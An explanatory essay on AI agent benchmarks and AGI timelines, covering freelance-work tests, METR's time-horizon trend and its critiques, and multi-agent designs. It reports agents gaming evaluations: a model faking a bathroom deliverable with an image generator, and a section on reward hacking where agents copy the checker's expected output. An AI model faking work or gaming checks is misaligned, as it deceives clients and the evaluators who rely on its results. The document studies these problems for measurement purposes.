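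The agent gets the brief and the files and submits its result without talking to the client. Three people then compare the result with the professional's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Manus, a commercial agent, had the highest completion rate of the six agents in the October 2025 results, at 2.5%, or about six projects. GPT-5 completed 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth less than average, totaling $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

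The judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. One deliverable could have several of these faults. An agent might submit eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or draw a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues say many failures happened because agents could not check their own work and fix the mistakes.

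The judges reportedly agreed in 94.4% of cases, but almost every project failed, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement is more informative for the comparisons between two agents' deliverables, where it was 56.9%, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

AI models did much better on GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations devised tasks based on their work, and experts compared the models' results with those of a human professional. In the first round, the experts rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the human's in just under half of the cases. Newspapers could therefore report in the autumn of 2025 both that AI was close to matching professionals and that it failed at more than 97% of professional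 work.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two tests with a third, APEX-Agents. The table shows the best scores as of February 2026.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240, mostly with visual output | 480 from investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 1,320, mostly research and writing |
| Origin | Real freelance projects | Professionals wrote them, with revisions to make them hard for models | Professionals wrote them |
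| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Material for the agent | Only what it needs | Much more than it needs | Only what it needs |
| Judge | Human experts | A language model with a checklist | Human experts |
| Best score | 4% | 30% | 74% |

Project length doesn't fit the evidence well as an explanation for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, although Brand and Burnham give it as one reason. When the index's developers grouped its projects in 2026 by how long the professionals had needed, agents did not succeed less often on the longer ones. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but only the middle score, though this is weaker evidence because its tasks were deliberately hard.

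The kind of output probably matters more. A typical GDPval task asks for a price quotation in a spreadsheet, a report on an insurance claim or an email about a pension plan. A language model can reread and correct its own report. To check an animation, an agent has to play it and notice that the movement looks wrong, and models are weaker at this than at reading text. The few projects that agents completed in 2025 support this explanation. They included writing reports and programming interactive charts, and the two tests roughly agree on work of that sort.

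The choice of tasks also affects the scores on both tests. Mazeika and colleagues needed projects whose results judges could inspect in a web browser, so they left out back-end programming (work on the parts of a website or app that users don't see). Agents are good at programming, so the automation rate is probably too low as an estimate for remote work in general. But Mazeika and colleagues also left out tutoring, project management and other work that involves clients or colleagues, which agents might do badly. GDPval has a similar gap, because its task descriptions contain everything the client wants. In an actual firm, the person writing the quotation might first have to find out which of three price lists is current and whether the customer was promised a discount.

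Brand and Burnham therefore don't think even a perfect score on these tests would mean AI could take over whole jobs. They expect jobs to change in something like the way programming has, where programmers now spend less time writing code and more time planning, delegating and checking. That would still be a large change in how people work.

### From 2.5% to about 16%

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported that the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 16.1% by July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved that rate. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, testers evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital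 Labor Automation* gives the rate as 15.8%, which would be 38 of 240 projects.

Some of this increase may come from better test conditions rather than better models. Brand and Burnham report that in 2025 the agents had one hour for projects that took professionals 29 hours on average, and worked on computers with little of the relevant software. In 2026 the testers allowed up to 24 hours and provided more than 30 professional programs, as well as a powerful graphics processor for projects that needed one. They also added a second agent as a critic, which opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it approves the result or the money runs out. This partly makes up for the agents' difficulty in checking their own work.

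The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects changes in both models and harnesses. Comparing models tested in 2026 comes closer to isolating the effect of the model. With the new setup, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%, and Fable 5 completed 15.8%. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more per token and the testers wanted most projects to finish within budget. The larger budget alone seems unlikely to explain a near doubling, so the model itself must have improved considerably.

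Individual projects show the improvement, though the work is often still not good enough to sell. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. In another project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a realistic picture of it. Like the agent that renamed a colleague, it skipped the hard part. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

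Fakes like this are a particular problem when a language model does the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until its overall success rate for older models matched that of human judges. For newer models, its success rates were far too high. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, and agents are bad at this kind of computer use. Tests with automatic judges may therefore exaggerate progress as models get better at producing work that looks finished.

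The best GDPval result in February 2026 was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro. Experts preferred its work in 60% of cases and called a tie in another 14%. This score can reasonably be compared with the 2025 result of just under half, because the tasks and the method of comparison were the same. However, about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened than it was for the professional, who had to work without hindsight.

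### Using a computer

Many jobs require operating programs made for people, with menus, buttons and pop-up windows. The usual test of this in 2025 was OSWorld, which has 369 tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. A script checks the state of the computer after each task. When researchers introduced the test in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 61.4% on a corrected version of the test.

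OSWorld 2.0 has since replaced the original OSWorld as the test for the most capable agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for Astra, compared with 70.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 65.7% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score isn't comparable with the human score of 72% on the old test, so it doesn't show that agents have caught up with people. The new test has different tasks, OpenAI used only those that work without an internet connection, and the score includes partial credit.

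Astra's 72.6% score includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that Astra finishes 72.6% of the tasks. An agent that met nine out of ten requirements on every task would score 90% without completing any of them. If the requirement it missed was saving the file, the user would have nothing to use.

The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is sounder because both were tested on the same version. Astra scored about 7 points higher and, in OpenAI's simulations of speed, took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for the older model. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a crowded screen, the score rose from 76.9% to 92.7%, so agents should now be less likely to miss the "x" on a pop-up window.

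The same page gives results for AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. Astra scored 41.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 18.1%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 30.3% from TheAgentCompany, because the tasks are different, but they suggest that models can still improve quickly at this general kind of work and have a lot left to improve. The page's figures come from OpenAI, which was launching a product, and each is the best score a model reached at any level of reasoning effort.

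### A shop with a model as its manager

In most tests, an agent has one task and carries nothing over from earlier work. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model, which was given the name Claudius, decided what to stock, set prices and answered customers on the office chat service, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge.

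Claudius could find suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Employees repeatedly talked it into giving discounts. When one of them pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

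None of these decisions is difficult, and the arithmetic is easy for a model that can solve competition mathematics. Claudius failed because it could not stay focused on making a profit over weeks of friendly conversation with customers who enjoyed getting the better of it.

Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. Newer models ran the shop and had better records of customers and stock, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. As with the Remote Labor Index, the model and the harness had changed at the same time. Claudius was still easy to persuade. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until somebody mentioned that US law prohibits trade in onion futures.

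Project Vend was one shop with unusually mischievous customers, so its profit or loss is weak evidence about other businesses. It is more useful as a record of problems that don't come up when an agent has a single task with a clear end.

### Passing once and passing every time

An employer usually needs the same job done many times. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of processing an invoice correctly. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that it gets eight invoices right in a row is

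0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. To get eight in a row right 80% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 97% on each.

Attempts are not usually independent, though. An agent that always gets four kinds of invoice right and always gets a fifth kind wrong could also average 80%, and it would pass eight times out of eight on 80% of the invoices. Results on τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents handle customer service requests, fall between these two cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the test's online shop tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% of them eight times out of eight. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 2%. So the model solved some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

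For an employer, this distinction can matter more than the average. If the agent always fails on invoices in a foreign currency, the firm can give those to a person and leave the rest to the agent. If it fails on one invoice in five with no pattern, someone has to check every invoice, which removes much of the saving.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this question more broadly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 14 models on how consistent they were between attempts, how well they handled small changes in the task or the tools, how predictable their failures were, and how much harm their errors did. They found that reliability had improved only a little, while average scores had risen much faster. This fits the experience of people who see a new model set a record and then fail at something simple.

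The models they tested came out before Fable 5 and Astra, so their finding may no longer hold to the same extent. OpenAI's own tests suggest some improvement. On computer tasks chosen because they tend to provoke bad behaviour, Astra caused a harmful or unintended outcome in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, Astra made misleading claims about its own abilities 4.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the older model. These tests measured how harmful or dishonest an agent's errors are. An employer can't use them to judge whether Astra will process the same invoice correctly eight times in a row.

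### Programmers with and without AI

Agents first attracted many paying users in programming. AI Futures Project notes that by September 2025, Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. People evidently found it worth paying for, but these figures don't measure how much faster they worked.

In early 2025, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial to test whether AI tools make experienced software developers faster. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, most developers chose a code editor with built-in AI, running the Claude models of the time. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but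 they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they had taken 80 minutes with it, but they had taken 119. One plausible reason for the error is that waiting for a model and correcting its code can feel like less work than writing the code, even if it takes longer.

The trial was small, and it tested AI under difficult conditions. These developers knew their projects far better than any model did, and the projects had high standards that nobody had fully written down. Someone new to a codebase, or someone who wanted a quick prototype, might have gained a good deal. The tools of early 2025 were also much weaker than those of a year later. The result is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do for programmers now, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

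That affects how much weight to give a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median answer was that AI made their coding twice as fast. The staff were using newer tools and doing different work, so they may well have been faster. But they were estimating their own speedup, as were the developers in METR's trial, whose estimates were off by almost 40 percentage points. Anthropic's staff also work for the company that sells the tools.

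METR began a second trial in August 2025 and described the first results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took about 4% less time, and the range again included no effect.

METR warned that these estimates were probably too low, because the experiment required developers to do some of their tasks without AI and many were no longer willing to. Some declined to take part. Others held back the tasks for which they most wanted help, so the trial missed work on which AI might have saved the most time. Their reluctance shows how much they had come to value the tools, but it is weak evidence that the tools made them faster, because developers in the first trial also valued the tools while being slowed down by them.

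## The argument from the growing length of tasks

METR, which ran both trials with developers, is better known for a chart of how long a task AI agents can complete. The length has doubled every few months, and anyone who extends the line soon arrives at tasks that would take a person a month or a year. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that technology optimists cite the chart as evidence that AGI is close, while some chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. Spelled out, the argument is:

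1. The tasks that agents can complete are getting longer at an exponential rate.
2. This growth will continue until the tasks are a month or a year long.
3. A system that can complete tasks of that length is AGI, or close to it.

The argument supports the sufficiency claim, since it assumes developers only have to keep improving current agents. It fits the economic definition of AGI best, because employers pay people for projects that take weeks or months. The investment firm Sequoia Capital goes further and equates long-horizon agents with AGI.

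### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that it would succeed at in half its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this is not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might finish a two-hour task in half an hour.

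METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The professionals have about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times, so it uses an expert's estimate.

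Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

METR then puts the model in a harness, adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task of the main set. Software checks the results. To these successes and failures METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that can be written as

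p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ T50)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, T50 is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If T50 is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task, a 50% chance on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two.

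The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date and fit a trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. It adds that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so the data are little help in estimating where a ceiling might be.

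### From four minutes to sixteen hours

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR (2026), which published a larger set of tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1*, in January and used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time was about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Changing the tasks considerably altered the estimates for some models, such as GPT-5, whose horizon was 137 minutes on the old set and 214 on the new one.

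In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a statistical fit from following its data too closely. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The first four rows of the table predate the correction, so they may be a little high compared with the last two.

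The uncertainty about any one model is much larger than 20%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model sometimes fails, but few of its tasks are long enough. Only five of the 31 long tasks in the January set had times from people who had done them. METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with this set, so the entry for Mythos Preview is best read as above the range the set can reliably measure. In June METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not consider them robust either.

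METR has started to look for other evidence. METR (2026) chose five tasks for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, including a contest to train a small language model quickly, and asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. In November METR also added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its chart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially and that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

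*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much of the trend could be an artefact of the method by repeating the analysis without treating the human times as exact. A systematic error in those times, as large as the spread between individual people, would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope.

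ErnestScribbler had no data to test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to the most capable people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, which would lower the measured horizons of the newest models most. The true growth would then be faster than METR's figure.

ErnestScribbler and METR both assume that a doubling of task length adds the same difficulty anywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

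This makes the rise between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 look less impressive, since much of it was on the easy part of the scale, but it can't explain the rise after that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already at 60 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later. That is about three and a half doublings, or one roughly every hundred days, all on the part of the scale where longer tasks are harder. The growth in the length of software tasks seems to be real, though nobody knows the current horizon to within a factor of two.

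### Extending the line

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. The number of doublings from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes is

log₂(10,020 ÷ 320) ≈ 5

A year of work takes another 3.6 doublings. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, METR's three doubling times give these dates:

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | February 2027 | December 2027 |
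| 131 days (since 2023) | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 196 days (since 2019) | July 2028 | June 2030 |

The projected dates depend more on the choice of trend than on the starting point. If Opus 4.5's horizon was really 20% lower, each date would be one or two months later. An error by a factor of 2.3 would shift the dates by three and a half to eight months. By comparison, the fast and slow trends reach year-long tasks two and a half years apart.

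So far the 89-day trend has predicted better than the 196-day trend. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon, the 89-day trend predicts about 15 hours for early April 2026 and the 196-day trend predicts between eight and nine. METR measured at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Forecasters who followed the 196-day trend underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Opus 4.6 was already halfway to 24 hours by February.

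The fast line rests on only two years of data, though, and estimates from short periods change quickly. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was around 135 days for that year and 185 days for 2024. He had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring horizons of eight hours by then, but horizons were still shorter than that.

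The recent fast growth in task length could plausibly be temporary. Companies used to use only a small part of their training computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part many times over without increasing their total budget much. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. On this view, the trend would slow towards its older rate in 2026 or 2027, and agents would manage month-long tasks closer to 2028 than to February 2027.

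AI could also speed up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mainly because of AI assistance. If that continues, progress could outpace even the 89-day line. The chart can't show this effect because it records only how fast horizons grew, not why.

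### Success half the time

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects that succeeding half the time is a very low standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* he points out that unreliability has always been the main problem with this kind of AI, and that a chart of 50% success doesn't address it. An 80% version of the chart has the same general shape but much shorter horizons. He sees no data for 95% or 99% success.

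How much shorter should they be? The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple answer in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. The chance of getting through a task of length t is then

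S(t) = 0.5^(t ÷ T50)

An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would succeed on half of four-hour tasks, a quarter of eight-hour tasks and a sixteenth of 16-hour tasks. Solving the equation for S = 0.8 gives t = 0.32 × T50, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of it.

Ord found that the constant-failure-rate model fitted METR's early data well, but later AI models depart from it. METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, the "4 hours and 50 minutes" used as an example in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). From that figure, the constant-failure-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, compared with a predicted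 44 minutes at 80%.

Opus 4.5 therefore failed short tasks much more often than Ord's model predicts. With a half-life of 289 minutes, it should have completed 94% of 27-minute tasks, but it completed about 80%. Something other than task length must have caused many of those failures.

METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As with GPT-4o on τ-bench, chance alone doesn't explain this pattern. The results suggest that GPT-5 can solve some kinds of problem and not others, and that both kinds occur among short and long tasks. Ord's model could still hold if each task had its own failure rate, but it would then no longer predict the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon alone.

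Retrying helps only with random failures. If an agent succeeds at random half the time, and a program can tell whether it has succeeded, running it four times will produce at least one good result in 94% of cases. But running a month-long project four times would be expensive.

METR responds to the complaint about reliability by saying that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If so, a stricter standard only delays the forecast dates. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings, so agents would reach month-long tasks at 80% success 10 months later than at 50% on the fast trend and 22 months later on the slow one.

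This holds better over several years than from one model to the next. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the original 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 to 27 minutes. The 80% horizon then caught up. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at 4 hours for Mythos Preview.

There is hardly any evidence about horizons at 99% reliability. Extending Opus 4.5's logistic curve that far gives a horizon of about seven seconds, while Ord's formula gives about four minutes. METR says that measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Marcus is right that nobody has shown such reliability. METR's trend is not much help for work where one error in a hundred is too many, such as sending out payments.

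### Tasks that are unlike most work

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where AI companies have concentrated their training. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the best models at the time, and that many of those were security contests and machine-learning exercises. A company could buy training material for such tasks, and one or two extra successes would raise the horizon noticeably. The essay doesn't accuse companies of training for the chart, but they have commercial reasons to want these skills, so METR measures what they are already working on.

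METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The data for many of the other areas are less robust.

If the trends are parallel, a field in which horizons are a hundred times shorter than in software is about 6.6 doublings behind, or a year and a half on the fast trend and three and a half years on the slow one. Under the economic definition, AGI would then arrive field by field over several years. If horizons grow more slowly in some fields because nobody can check the results automatically, those fields will fall further behind software.

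Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and they can be done without consulting anyone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* rated tasks by how "messy" they were, meaning how far they shared awkward features of real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. It argues that this should have been the headline, since METR's paper itself treats those tasks as closer to real work.

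In the argument's defence, the same paper found that models were improving at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This is a fair point about the trend, and the models tested are now far out of date. But the horizon is still not a sound description of what an agent can do at work. METR agrees, and reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. A project might reject an agent's code even when it passes every test.

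The human times have a similar problem, because METR's professionals had never seen the code before. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate that Naam cites. At that ratio, a month-long task on METR's scale would take an insider about 17 hours, or two working days. Naam's own figures for real work inside AI companies are even lower, with agents succeeding 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and in November 2026 none of them met its standard for an employee.

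METR's November update is the best attempt so far to measure what the original tasks leave out. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved on the design exercise, where METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Nobody can yet turn two such grades into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

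### Cheating

Reward hacking can also distort the horizons, for example when an agent finds the program that checks the answer and copies the expected output. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious attempts, which several people then review to decide how to score them.

A few undetected cheats can greatly raise a model's measured horizon because success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model with a success curve like Opus 4.5's completes half of all five-hour tasks honestly and another tenth by cheating. If the reviewers miss the cheats and the rest of the curve shifts in proportion, the horizon rises from five hours to ten, which would look like three months of progress at a doubling time of 89 days.

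Scoring every detected cheat as a failure can underestimate an agent's horizon, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. The true horizon then lies between this score and the one that counts cheats as successes. Cheating matters most for comparisons between neighbouring models. It matters much less for a rise from minutes to hours, which is far too large for missed cheats to explain unless they had become the normal way of passing. But longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to find a shortcut and give reviewers more to read, so the problem will probably grow along the part of the trend line that matters for the argument.

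### What a month-long task requires

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a good reason to care about task length. Agents often seemed to know how to do each step of a job but fail to string the steps together. If that is their main weakness, an agent that can keep working for a month has overcome it and already knows how to do the individual steps.

The evidence on reliability suggests this account is incomplete, since agents also failed consistently at some short tasks. So does the Remote Labor Index, where agents did no worse on longer projects.

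Human jobs also change while people are doing them. Suppose an engineer spends a month replacing the payment system of the online shop with the faulty discounts. In the first week she learns how the old code works. In the second, the owner mentions that wholesale customers pay by invoice, which nobody had written down. In the third, she realizes that her design was wrong and has to persuade the owner to accept a delay. By the end she can do the next such job in half the time. To do all this, an agent would need some form of continual learning, or notes good enough to replace it, and would have to notice what it had not been told. It would be reasonable to call such an agent close to AGI in the economic sense, at least if it could do the same in other occupations.

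METR's chart, however, shows a trend in tasks that lack most of these features, because METR designed them to be self-contained and to have results that software can check. A month-long task of that kind might be rewriting a large program in another programming language so that it gives the same outputs. This would be extremely useful, but an agent could do it without talking to a customer or learning an unwritten rule.

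So the argument uses "month-long task" in two ways. If it means a longer version of the tasks METR measures, the trend supports the forecast, but an agent could reach the target and still be far from AGI. If it means a month of the engineer's work, success would be strong evidence of AGI in the economic sense, but the trend was never measured on such work. An advocate can connect the two by showing that horizons on open-ended work follow the same curve some years behind. The similar rates on messy tasks in 2025 are some evidence for this. Naam's comparison is some evidence against it, since he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

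The argument is weaker under the other two definitions of AGI. A long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of ability in vision, hearing or the other areas that Hendrycks and colleagues score. It is even weaker evidence of efficient learning, because METR records how long a task takes a person, not how much training the model needed to do it.

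## The argument that many agents together could be general

METR's chart measures one agent at a time, but some researchers expect AGI to arrive as a system of many limited agents, much like a firm that can complete projects none of its employees could do alone. If these researchers are right, a gap in one agent's abilities matters less, as long as another agent can fill it.

### Services instead of a single mind

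In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) set out an early version of this idea under the name Comprehensive AI Services. He pictures AI as a growing collection of services, each performing some kind of task, such as translation. One of them builds new services when people need something that no existing service can do. The collection could therefore become general without containing any single general agent. Agents are just one class of product that it can supply.

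Without the development service, even a large collection would only be a fixed list of skills. Drexler separates learning from competence, so a translation service doesn't have to learn while it translates, as long as something else in the system can learn. The company imagined earlier, which trains a model for one occupation after another, works similarly, except that people do the development. Drexler's scheme therefore depends on AI taking over AI research.

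*Orchestrating Intelligence*, from his newsletter *AI Prospects*, describes a halfway stage in which AI assistants help cardiologists adapt an existing model to cardiology without needing machine-learning experts. This would make specialist models much cheaper, but the cardiologists would still have to decide what to build.

### From one learner to a network of agents

In *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to show mathematically that a system of agents beats a single model. They start with one model, add a router that sends each input to a specialist, and end with a network of agents that pass work to each other.

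In this argument, each input is a list of D numbers, or a point in a D-dimensional space. There are K tasks, and task k makes up a share α_k of the work. Inputs for task k vary in only d_k independent ways, where d_k is much smaller than D. For example, a photograph of a clock may contain a million pixels, but if only the two hands move, two numbers describe everything that changes. The largest d_k is called d_max.

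**One model.** Training a single model means finding one set of weights, θ, with the lowest average loss:

Σ α_k × L_k(θ)

Here L_k(θ) is the loss on task k. Suppose the model has a single weight and two equally common tasks, with losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the loss on each task is 1, while two specialist models could each reach a loss of 0 on their own task. Liao and colleagues call this the Average Trap.

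**A router with specialists.** The router looks at the input and chooses a specialist. With N training examples in total, Liao and colleagues estimate the errors as

single model: N^(−1/D)

router with specialists: K × N^(−1/d_max)

The difference comes from how many examples it takes to fill a space. Ten evenly spaced points cover a line one metre long at intervals of about 10 centimetres. The same spacing takes 100 points in a square and 10,000 in a four-dimensional cube. A specialist needs fewer examples because it only has to cover the few dimensions of its own task.

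Suppose an online shop has two tasks, setting prices and estimating delivery times (K = 2). Each request consists of four numbers (D = 4), but each task depends on only two (d_max = 2). With 10,000 examples, the single model's error is 10,000^(−1/4) = 0.1, and the error with a router and two specialists is 2 × 10,000^(−1/2) = 0.02. The single model would need 6.25 million examples to match that. The formulas leave out constants, so these figures are meaningful only as a comparison between the two designs.

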